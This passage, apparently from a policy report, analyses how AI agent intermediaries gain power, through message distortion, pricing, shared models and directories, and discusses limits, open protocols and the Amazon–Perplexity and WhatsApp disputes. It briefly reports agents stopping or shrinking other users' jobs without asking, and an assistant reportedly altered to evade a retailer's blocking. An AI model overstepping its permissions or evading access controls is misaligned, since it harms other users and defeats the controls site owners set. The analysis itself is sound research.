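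The managers usually followed this advice, without knowing that the algorithm no longer produced it. They also gave the officers a regular place in management meetings. Waardenburg and colleagues describe the officers' role as changing from messenger to interpreter to curator.

The managers could have looked at the predictions themselves or called the data scientists, but they found the system too complicated and wanted short answers. The officers knew local conditions, so their advice may well have been better than the algorithm's, but the fieldwork wasn't designed to test that. An AI agent that explains technical material to busy people could gain influence in the same way, even if everyone is free to read the original.

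### Distortion that nobody intended

Intermediaries also change messages by accident, and the damage can build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about each article. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

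Models newer than GPT-3.5 also lose a lot of detail when their instructions let them choose what to keep. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on a short news report 100 times in a row, with instructions to share "the important parts" each time. Only 34% of the report's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt were often lost. In companion experiments, people rated text that had been through such a chain as more credible than the original, but remembered fewer of the facts.

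Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured this in medical text and found that one Claude 4.5 model's distortion score rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five.

Models do much better when they only have to copy. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told agents to pass on all twelve facts in a brief. After six steps, a strong model had preserved at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a very small model had kept between 61% and 82%. Agents that copy faithfully also copy other agents' mistakes. When Zeng planted a wrong name partway along the small model's chains, it was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format.

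Most intermediaries have to work with what they receive, which is harder than passing it on unchanged. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models made ten edits to a document and undid each one before starting the next, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. Three of the leading models of spring 2026 corrupted 25% of the content on average. Most of the models tested did not have this problem with Python code.

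Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested newer models on knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves. A chain of eight agents took turns at a small game with hidden rules, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. With GPT-6 Astra, the chain lost 19% of what the single agent had learned. With the other five models, the loss was 26% to 48%.

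Most of the loss in the stronger models came from summarising earlier summaries. In the games where the two strongest models lost most, letting the writer of each note read the full record of earlier games recovered 70% and 82% of the loss without making the notes longer. An intermediary that keeps the originals and passes on only summaries therefore has an advantage over everyone further along the chain.

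Accidental distortion is not power in itself, because nobody chooses the result. But it makes long routes less reliable than short ones, so an intermediary on the shortest route may be able to charge for its position even when other routes exist. It also makes deliberate distortion harder to detect, since a recipient who finds a warning missing can't tell whether the agent dropped it by mistake or on its operator's instructions.

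### Setting the price

An intermediary that sets the price on both sides can take a larger cut without either side seeing it. Candelon and colleagues cite University of Oxford research on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, the company's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%, an extra 80p on a £20 trip. Drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

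Uber shows the passenger the fare and the driver the pay, but neither knows how it priced the other's side of the trip. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the algorithm caused the whole change. Drivers and passengers can switch to other apps, so Uber's power depends on how good those apps are locally.

Prices can also differ between customers. In December 2025, 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one supermarket, they were charged between $3.99 and $4.79 for the same dozen eggs, a difference of 20%. Instacart called the tests limited and random, and ended them within two weeks of the results becoming public. A shopper charged $4.79 had little reason to look elsewhere if they didn't know that someone else had paid $3.99.

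### Three agents under one policy

A map of individual accounts on Moltbook could miss an operator who ran many of them, and the same problem can hide this kind of power. Suppose two communities of ten people have no direct links between them, but three AI agents are each linked to all twenty people. Any of the three agents can then connect anyone in one community to anyone in the other.

There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of people who need an agent to reach each other. None of the three agents is essential, because every pair can use either of the other two. Each agent gets a third of a point for each pair, so its betweenness is 33.3.

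Now suppose one company can set the policy of all three agents. If it holds back a competitor's offers, switching to another of the three makes no difference. The company is essential for all 100 pairs, although no link has changed.

| Who sets the agents' policies | Pairs that depend on a single company | Rent if an essential company takes a third |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 0 | 0 |
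| One company for two agents, another for the third | 0 | 0 |
| One company for all three | 100 | 33.3 units |

The second row assumes that the independent agent has enough capacity to serve all 100 pairs. If it can serve only 20, the other 80 still depend on the larger company, regardless of what the map shows.

Separate ownership may not prevent coordination either. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents, it treated the company as a party to coordination between the landlords. Three operators that buy their agents' pricing rules from one supplier could end up in much the same position as those landlords, even if they never speak to each other.

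### The company behind the model

An agent's operator often uses a model made by a separate company. The operator decides whom the agent contacts, what it may pass on and what it charges. The model provider can change the model's behaviour for many operators at once, raise its price or withdraw it.

The e-book experiment suggests that the operator's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Salvi and colleagues tested chatbots running on models from five companies and found no significant differences between the models within any condition. But telling a chatbot to promote sponsored books, instead of just listing them first, raised the share of readers who chose one from 26.8% to 61.2%.

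Hammond and colleagues are more concerned about the provider's position. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar ones. Those models become critical nodes in the network, and an update could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once. In the illustration, if three separate companies ran their agents on the same model, no single company would be essential, but an outage at the provider could cut off all 100 pairs.

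This dependence is weaker if operators can switch models quickly. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that new developers had recently produced cheaper models that matched the leading ones. If customers can leave within a day, a provider can still interrupt their work but would struggle to dictate terms for long.

Agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they tend to have the same blind spots and so are less able to correct each other's errors. If each of the three agents misreads 5% of requests and their errors are independent, all three will misread about one request in 8,000. If a shared blind spot causes all their errors, all three will misread one in 20. Comparing the three agents' answers may therefore not reveal a mistake.

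### The case for one shared agent

A shared intermediary can also benefit the people who depend on it. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users competed for something limited, such as clinic appointments or a shared budget for running AI jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings were as follows.

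| What users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI jobs (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for releasing software fixes (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with information spread over several calls (cases resolved) | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, shared meals and trips, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

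The teams failed in several ways. Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything with the shared AI budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Letting agents message each other didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could share only patient notes and the calendar.

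Clearer rules closed much of the gap, and sometimes all of it. At the clinic, rules such as not putting off urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those rules. In the software queue, teams reached 97% of the best possible value when every agent knew the order of priority and a lead agent dropped the last fix. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead. Shared rules may therefore give users many of the benefits of a shared intermediary.

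The study did not test a coordinator whose operator had interests of its own. Nobody paid the coordinator to put one user's job first, its operator took no fee, and no user could leave for a competing service. The e-book experiment shows how readily a model follows an operator who wants to steer people.

The coordinator's advantage over separate agents also limits how much such an operator could take. On the shared budget, the Opus 5 coordinator produced 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents produced 30%. An operator could therefore keep just over half of what the coordinator produced before the users as a group would do better with their own agents. In the software queue, it could keep about 12%. If the separate agents there knew the order of priority, they would do better than the coordinator even if its operator kept nothing.

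## Would limits on links, contact rates or exposure prevent concentration?

A regulator or platform could try to stop any operator from gaining a powerful position between others by limiting how many links each participant has, how often it makes contact, or how often a directory shows it to others. It could also deliver everyone's messages at the same moment, or have a planner suggest which links to form or cut. Each measure helps in at least one model or experiment, but an operator can get around most of them by running more agents.

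### Capping the number of links

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a low enough cap on links per participant replaces the star with a cycle in which everyone earns the same, but routes in a cycle are long. If 1,000 participants may have only two links each, the average distance between two of them is about 250 steps, compared with just under two in a star. Distance alone does not reduce earnings in the model. In practice, if agents summarised a message at every step, it would lose most of its detail long before it arrived.

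A looser cap could avoid this. With 50 links, a participant can reach 50 others directly and up to 50 × 49 = 2,450 more in two steps, so 1,000 participants could all be within two steps of each other. But the cap doesn't guarantee that participants will choose links that connect everyone this closely.

A cap on links also does not restrain brokers who need few of them. In the network of seven, X has only two links but is essential for nine pairs. A cap of three would not affect X, but it would stop A and D from bypassing X with a direct link, because each already has three links. B and E could still link directly, since each has only two.

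Copies are the bigger problem, because an operator with 20 agents, each capped at 50 links, still has 1,000 links. The agents can share information through a private database, so they don't need links with each other. Even if all 20 had to link to each other under the cap, each would have 31 links left, or 620 in total. If every link goes to a different person, one agent with 50 links can connect 1,225 pairs of people, while 20 agents with a shared database can connect 499,500.

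### Knowing who owns an agent

With a cap of 50 links per agent, the average operator on Moltbook, who had registered 88 agents, could have had 4,400 links. A cap therefore has to apply to the operator, and whoever enforces it must know which agents belong to the same operator.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems that would tie an agent's actions to the agent itself, its user or another responsible party. To enforce a cap, such a system would only need to establish whether two agents have the same owner, without revealing publicly who the owner is. That privacy matters to someone quietly looking for a new job, for example.

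It is still hard to establish reliably who owns an agent. A company can register agents through subsidiaries or pay other people to register them. Separate owners can also coordinate through a shared supplier, as in the RealPage case. If nobody can form a link without an ID, everyone depends on the organisation that issues IDs. Having several issuers would reduce its power, but they would have to compare records to catch an owner who had obtained an ID from each.

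A cap on the number of links each owner can hold would also restrict some services that have many links but little power. A group of clinics with 30,000 patients needs 30,000 links to send them reminders, though the patients may have no wish to reach each other. A broker between two industries might have more power with only a few dozen links. A regulator could exempt the clinics, but it would then have to judge what each operator does with its links, which is much harder than counting them.

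### Limiting or charging for contact

Limits on contact rates have worked on AI agents, at least in the short run, as Moltbook's posting limits showed. But Moltbook could enforce its rules on its own server. When an agent uses email, several messaging services and a company's private network, no single operator can count all its messages.

A charge is more flexible than a limit because an operator can still send an extra message if it is worth the price. But a charge designed for efficiency might not make a network more equal. The taxes that Farboodi and colleagues derive, for example, would increase middlemen's share of meetings.

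A charge that kept rising with each extra contact would do more to restrain the largest participants. In the contact-rate model, traders with unlimited contact rates emerge only if the cost of one more contact levels off at high rates. If that cost kept climbing, no trader would find it worthwhile to add contacts without limit. But identical traders would still choose different contact rates as long as the charge rose smoothly and trade remained worthwhile.

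Charges that rise with volume also give operators a reason to split their traffic across accounts. Suppose each account's first 1,000 messages a day are free and every further message costs one cent. An operator that sends 20,000 messages a day from one account pays $190, but pays nothing if it spreads them evenly over 20 accounts. With a flat charge of one cent a message, the operator would pay $200 either way, so applying the charge doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

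The flat charge also falls on people who want to bypass a broker. In a star with equal shares, a direct link is worth one-sixth of a unit (about 0.17) to each of the two people who build it. If messaging charges raise the cost of keeping that link from 0.10 to 0.20 units, the two people will stay with the broker, and the charge will protect the central position it was meant to weaken.

Setting a limit at the right level would also be difficult. Farboodi and colleagues prove that any distribution of contact rates can meet their conditions for efficiency under some pattern of costs. A regulator who sees a few agents making most of the contacts would therefore also need to know what contact costs them to tell whether they are making too many.

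Governments can collect small charges on transactions. Around 2020, the United States collected roughly 2 cents per $1,000 of securities traded, and many European countries had similar taxes. The more selective taxes that Farboodi and colleagues derive remain a theoretical proposal for AI agents.

### Delivering messages in batches

Batching reduces the advantage of being first, whereas charges make frequent contact more expensive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed that stock exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second, then carry out all possible trades at a single price that balances supply and demand.

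Suppose a seller has offered 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.05. In continuous trading, the first of three fast firms to respond can buy them all and gain £50. With an auction every tenth of a second, the seller usually has time to withdraw the offer. If not, the three firms bid against each other and raise the price to about £10.05, so the seller gets the £50.

A lead of 10 millionths of a second, like those in the London races, is then almost worthless. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart, it matters only when the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or about once in 10,000 times.

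The evidence from real markets is less conclusive than the arithmetic. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the savings using races in a continuous market, and did not observe an exchange that had switched to batch auctions. In Europe, the Dutch regulator still reported growing concentration while batch auctions gained business, but traders could choose where to trade, so this isn't a clean test.

Some exchanges use a speed bump, a short delay before an order takes effect. If every order waits equally long, the fastest firm's order still takes effect first. A speed bump protects the seller in the example only if sellers can withdraw offers without the delay, but then buyers can no longer be sure that a posted offer will still be there when their order arrives.

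Batching suits messages that compete for the same thing and can wait. A factory could open all its bids at five o'clock, and a clinic could allocate cancelled appointments once an hour. An agent that replies in a second would then have no advantage over a person who replies in twenty minutes. Batching doesn't suit urgent messages, and it makes conversations very slow. A twelve-message negotiation would last about two hours if the service delivered messages every ten minutes.

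Batching doesn't limit how many people an agent contacts. The organiser still controls the deadline, and an intermediary can still hold back a rival's bid until the batch has closed. An operator can also improve its chances by submitting copies of its request. If ten operators make equally good requests for one appointment and the clinic draws lots, each has a 10% chance. If one operator submits 20 copies while the others submit one each, its chance rises to 20 in 29, or 69%.

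### Changing what directories show

An agent can't link to a supplier it has never heard of, so a directory or recommender can influence who becomes a hub without forbidding anything. The best evidence of the effect on people comes from Twitter, which began suggesting accounts to follow on 30 July 2010. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the week-long roll-out. New links rose by 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day.

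Everyone benefited, but popular accounts benefited most. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster than before, while those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. The share of new links that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%.

Twitter could produce this effect without promoting popular accounts especially heavily. It mostly suggested friends of friends, meaning accounts followed by the people a user already followed. Su and colleagues prove that, in a random network, this method suggests accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they have, so every account should grow by the same extra percentage. That addition makes a bigger difference to very popular accounts because, without suggestions, they were growing by only about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for accounts with a few hundred followers. If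 suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both, the popular accounts grow 50% faster and the smaller ones only 17% faster.

Users' own choices added to the gap. In October 2015 data, people were more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggested account if it was among the most popular. By then, Twitter was showing those accounts less often per follower than smaller ones. Su and colleagues also warn that, without a recommender, people might have relied on published lists of famous accounts, which could have produced even more concentration.

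If a directory reserved places for small agents, users would still tend to choose popular ones. Suppose small agents get half of the places, but users accept popular agents three times as often. Small agents will then get only a quarter of the new links. The directory could give them more places, but at some point it would be showing users agents that don't suit them.

Repeated suggestions can make a small advantage grow. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of suggestions on networks derived from half a million users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. In each round, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, and the links they accepted became data for the next round. In a network with a small, close-knit minority, methods that learn from the pattern of existing links gave the best-connected 1% of that minority more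 than 75% of the minority's exposure after five rounds. Choosing at random among friends of friends also increased inequality, but far more slowly.

The simulation exaggerates how closed the process is, because users formed links only when the recommender suggested them and never dropped any. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also let links form without recommendations. It found that friend-of-friend suggestions could make the number of links per person more equal at first and much less equal later. Some of the effect lasted after the suggestions stopped, because newcomers kept meeting people through links the recommender had created. A directory that tested a new rule for only a month might therefore miss harm that develops over several years.

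The method used to suggest links makes a large difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares five methods and finds that four favour accounts with many followers. The fifth, N2V, suggests accounts that are close to the user on a learned map of the network, and these aren't necessarily popular.

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated 1,000 users over 30 days and studied posts instead of links. When the site ranked all posts by popularity, a few posts got most of the attention, largely regardless of how well connected their creators were. Prioritizing posts from accounts that users followed spread attention over more posts but shifted it towards creators who already had many links. The simulated users reacted to posts at random, so the popular posts were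 no better than the rest. Early reactions still predicted later exposure almost perfectly under site-wide popularity ranking.

Collaborative filtering, which bases suggestions on what similar users chose, was among the methods that concentrated links fastest in Fabbri and colleagues' networks, but it kept every creator in circulation in Morini and colleagues' simulation. The results probably differ because the simulated users in Morini and colleagues' study had no preference for popular posts and their links never changed, so the method had no existing preference to amplify. Real users and AI agents do have such preferences.

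These studies measure popularity, which is different from brokerage. In the network of seven, a friend-of-friend recommender could suggest five links, each between strangers who share a contact. Four of these would link X to B, C, E or F, which would give X more links and leave it essential for all nine pairs. Only the fifth, between A and D, would bypass X. The recommender would never suggest linking B to E, because they are four steps apart.

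A rule against lasting brokers should therefore promote links between groups, even if neither group is unpopular. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on LinkedIn in which suggesting more distant contacts helped more people find jobs. However, people accept such suggestions less readily than introductions to friends of friends, and an operator that profits from the gap between groups has no reason to suggest contacts who would close it. If a directory ranks agents by number of customers, operators can also manipulate the ranking by having their agents hire each other.

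### Letting a planner rewire the group

Unlike a directory, a planner can suggest which links to cut as well as which to form. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to do this for groups of 16 people. In each of 15 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1, so the group did best if everyone cooperated, but each player could earn more in any given round by not cooperating.

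The planner saw all the links and everyone's latest choices, then suggested changes that players could accept or reject. The researchers trained it on simulated players whose behaviour they had fitted to data from real groups, then tested it on 208 people playing for money. Across all conditions, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

| How the links changed | Cooperation in the last round |
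|---|---|
| No changes | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that separates cooperators from the rest | 61.2% |
| Suggestions from the trained planner | 77.7% |

The planner almost always suggested links between cooperators and broke up links between uncooperative players. Early in the game, it often connected uncooperative players to cooperators, who seem to have led them to cooperate. Cooperation collapsed when another planner tried to connect everyone as fully as possible.

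The planner was meant to increase cooperation, and it did so by creating a well-connected core. Cooperators made up 96.7% of this core, while most players at the edge were uncooperative. Yet earnings were unusually equal, because players in the core also paid for more neighbours. For example, a player who cooperates with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate in return, receives 0.8 units and pays 0.5, earning 0.3. A player at the edge who gives nothing and has four cooperative neighbours earns 0.4.

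Nobody in this game could charge for connecting other people. In a market where brokers can, the same suggestions might make the core's position very profitable. A planner for such a market would need a different goal, such as reducing the number of pairs who depend on a single operator. McKee and colleagues didn't test such a planner.

The planner could also become the new centre. It lies on no path between players, so its betweenness is zero, but it has more information about the network than any player and influences who meets whom. A company that ran a planner for a market of AI agents could recommend its own agents to newcomers. A map of the links would show that those agents were popular, but not why. Players can reject the planner's suggestions, but this limits its power only if they can find partners another way.

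In a follow-up, McKee and colleagues made the danger easier to manage by writing a simple rule that imitated the trained planner, using only players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it suggested cutting a link between a cooperator and an uncooperative player 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. Groups cooperated about as much under this rule as under the original planner. A community could publish such a rule and check whether the suggestions followed it, which is much harder with a neural network. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns a trained planner into readable rules, although its planner distributes resources in simulated networks and does not change their links.

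McKee and colleagues ask who should fund and direct such a planner, and want the people affected to be able to withdraw from it. Large operators might withdraw first. They could also keep their most valuable links on private channels that the planner can't see, or run agents that cooperate mainly with each other to earn a place in the core.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost | Easy way around it |
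|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on links | Theory | Longer routes, fewer bypasses | Run more agents |
| Limit on contact rate | AI agents on one forum | Slows useful services too | Open more accounts |
| Rising charge on contact | Theory | Hard to set at the right level | Split messages between accounts |
| Batching | Theory and share-trading data | Delay | Deal outside the batch |
| Exposure rules | People on Twitter, simulations, some tests with AI agents | Less suitable suggestions | Fake popularity |
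| Planner | Groups of 16 people | Gives the planner information and influence | Use private links |

Tests with AI agents don't yet support a strong rule about whether limits prevent concentration. Hiding link counts did not prevent hubs, and Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that weakening the favoured agents' links helped only when those agents were less reliable. Moltbook's posting limits changed how much agents wrote, but nobody measured whether they changed which agents connected others.

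Batching and well-chosen suggestions have an advantage over caps because they don't treat having many links as the problem. In the network of seven, a single suggestion could end X's rent if B and E accepted it and had a way to reach each other.

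## Can open protocols and access rules keep other routes available?

Before B and E can bypass X in the network of seven, their agents must find each other, exchange messages in a format both understand, and have permission to connect. Technical standards can provide the format, but permission is harder to settle, and companies were disputing it in the United States and Europe in 2026.

### Closed platforms or an open web

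Agents could deal with each other on closed platforms or on an open web. On a closed platform, often called a walled garden, one company supplies people's assistants and decides which businesses they can contact. For example, when Meta launched free agents for business pages on Facebook and Instagram in March 2025, only users of its own platforms could reach them. On an open web of agents, any assistant can contact any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website.

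Bypassing a platform costs more when the platform is closed than when agents can use the open web. Suppose a traveller books a guest house through a platform that keeps $20 of each booking. By dealing directly, the traveller and the guest house could each save $10. On an open web, their agents might find each other and agree on terms at a cost of $2 to each side, so they would bypass the platform. On a closed platform, the traveller's assistant can't contact outside businesses. The traveller would have to search by hand or pay for a second assistant, and if that costs $15, which is more than the $10 saving, the platform keeps the booking.

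The owner of a closed platform can vet businesses, settle disputes and refund customers when an agent makes a mistake. Booking sites that offer these services might keep much of their trade even on an open web. But if assistants can easily switch to a competing site, no site can charge much more than the services are worth.

### How two agents connect

Two open standards cover much of the technical work of connecting agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and hand each other tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a shop's catalogue.

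Suppose the traveller's assistant uses A2A to book a room. It downloads the guest house's Agent Card, a short file that lists the agent's skills, its web address and the kinds of login it accepts. The guest house can publish this card at a standard address on its own website, so an assistant that knows the site doesn't need a central directory to find the card. The assistant then logs in, for example with a key or a temporary access token, and sends its request. The guest house's agent can answer at once, or open a task, ask for missing details such as the arrival date, and return the booking when it is ready.

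With MCP, the guest house would instead run a server that offers tools, such as one that checks for free rooms and one that reserves them. The assistant gets a list of the tools, picks one, fills in the dates and receives the result. The traveller can log in on the guest house's own page and give the assistant a token with limited permissions, so the assistant never sees the password.

Neither standard requires anyone to accept a connection. A2A leaves it to the two sides to arrange how the assistant gets its key, and the guest house can refuse to issue one. An assistant without a key can still use the ordinary website as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking, without the owner's cooperation, although the owner may object.

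### Where new hubs can form

If B's agent doesn't know E's address, someone still has to supply it. An open standard could free B from X but leave B dependent on whoever runs the address directory. Zhu (2026), in *The Internet of Agentic AI*, warns that attackers could impersonate agents, create large numbers of fake ones or plant false entries in a registry. These risks give people a good reason to rely on a few trusted services, which can then become hubs.

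| Service | When agents need it | What its owner could do | What would make it replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | To find a new partner | Leave a business out | Several registries with the same entries |
| Ranking | To choose among many partners | Put paying businesses first | Assistants that do their own ranking |
| Identity service | Whenever a partner checks who they are | Refuse or cancel an ID | Partners that accept IDs from several issuers |
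| Payment service | At every sale | Raise its fee or block a payment | Sellers that accept several services |

A registry's owner has power mainly over first contacts. Once B's agent has saved E's address, it doesn't need to look it up again. Others can also copy entries from the MCP project's public registry into their own. A payment service, by contrast, can take a fee from every sale, and an identity service can cut off an agent that already has many partners. Neither A2A nor MCP moves money itself, so companies have proposed separate payment standards, including one from Google and another from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe.

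The companies that created A2A and MCP no longer govern them alone. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Shared governance makes it harder for one company to rewrite a standard in its own favour, although large technology companies supply much of the money and engineering.

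A company that helps govern a shared standard can still decide who may connect to its own services. Amazon's cloud division was a founding member of the A2A project, and Amazon's online store later blocked other companies' agents.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says it detected the assistant in its shop in August 2025 and notified Perplexity, which then released new versions to avoid detection. Amazon sued that November. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for hiding when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop.

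The case began as a dispute about whose permission Perplexity needed to enter its users' Amazon accounts. The district court reasoned that Perplexity had permission from the users but not from Amazon, as FindLaw explains, and in March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to stay out. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended that order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's own computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. But only the user's browser contacts Amazon, which *Tool or Intruder*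 (Ropes & Gray, 2026), from the law firm, treats as central to the ruling. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But they kept their decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A provider whose agent logs in from the provider's own servers might have a weaker defense. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had earlier held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case from Amazon's but did not overturn it.

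In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. He also warns that if many websites set such terms, people could break them without knowing it.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the judges, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling covers only the facts then before the court, so it may protect Perplexity less if Amazon proves different facts.

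Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the shops Muse could use, and people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retailers accepted shopping agents while others, including Amazon, blocked them. Shops may not be able to use American hacking law to exclude these agents, but the ruling doesn't require shops to accept them.

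Even if Amazon admitted every agent, shoppers would not necessarily gain a second route to its sellers. Someone who uses Comet on Amazon still buys through Amazon, and the seller still pays Amazon's fees. But influence over the choice of product can shift from Amazon to the assistant, which can ignore Amazon's advertisements and recommendations and substitute its own.

An assistant that also checks sellers' own websites gives buyers a second route to those sellers. Suppose a potter sells mugs both on Amazon and on her own site. If assistants can find and use both, she no longer needs Amazon to sell her mugs. She and her buyers could then keep the share Amazon used to take, provided that buyers don't depend on a single assistant either.

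### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Amazon shut out Meta's agent, and Meta has also shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke, the EU's competition chief said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). These assistants used the WhatsApp for Business interface, through which companies exchange messages with their customers.

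In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from this interface, leaving only Meta AI. It readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban.

On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. The order is based on Article 102 of the EU's treaty, which bars companies from abusing a dominant position. The provisional order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Commission has used its power to issue provisional orders only twice under the current rules. It argued that rivals could be gone before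 an ordinary investigation ended.

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that the order gives some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, confirms that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access.

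The order gives WhatsApp users a choice of assistants, but each assistant still reaches them through WhatsApp. Meta still controls that route but can no longer reserve it for its own assistant or charge rivals to use it. People can also bypass WhatsApp by opening an assistant's own app. That alternative probably helps ChatGPT, which many people already use, more than it helps a small newcomer looking for its first customers.

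### What the Digital Markets Act adds

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. But each duty covers only a particular kind of connection.

Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service, such as WhatsApp, to exchange messages with competing services that ask for it. Someone on another service can then write to a WhatsApp user without opening a WhatsApp account. An AI company can't easily use this rule to put a chatbot on WhatsApp, because it concerns messages between the users of messaging services.

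Assistants benefit more directly from Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to give rivals free access to the operating-system features that their own services use. An assistant that can't respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps is a poor substitute for one that can. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rivals access to the Android features available to its Gemini assistant. Effective access would let people replace the assistant on their phone, although Google would still control the operating system.

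The DMA's rule on prices may do more to help people bypass a marketplace. Under Article 5(3), a gatekeeper can't stop businesses from offering lower prices on their own websites or on other platforms. The potter could therefore sell a mug for €20 on Amazon and €18 on her own site. Few shoppers would check both sites to save €2, but an assistant could do it every time if both sites gave it access.

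### Security and the cost of open access

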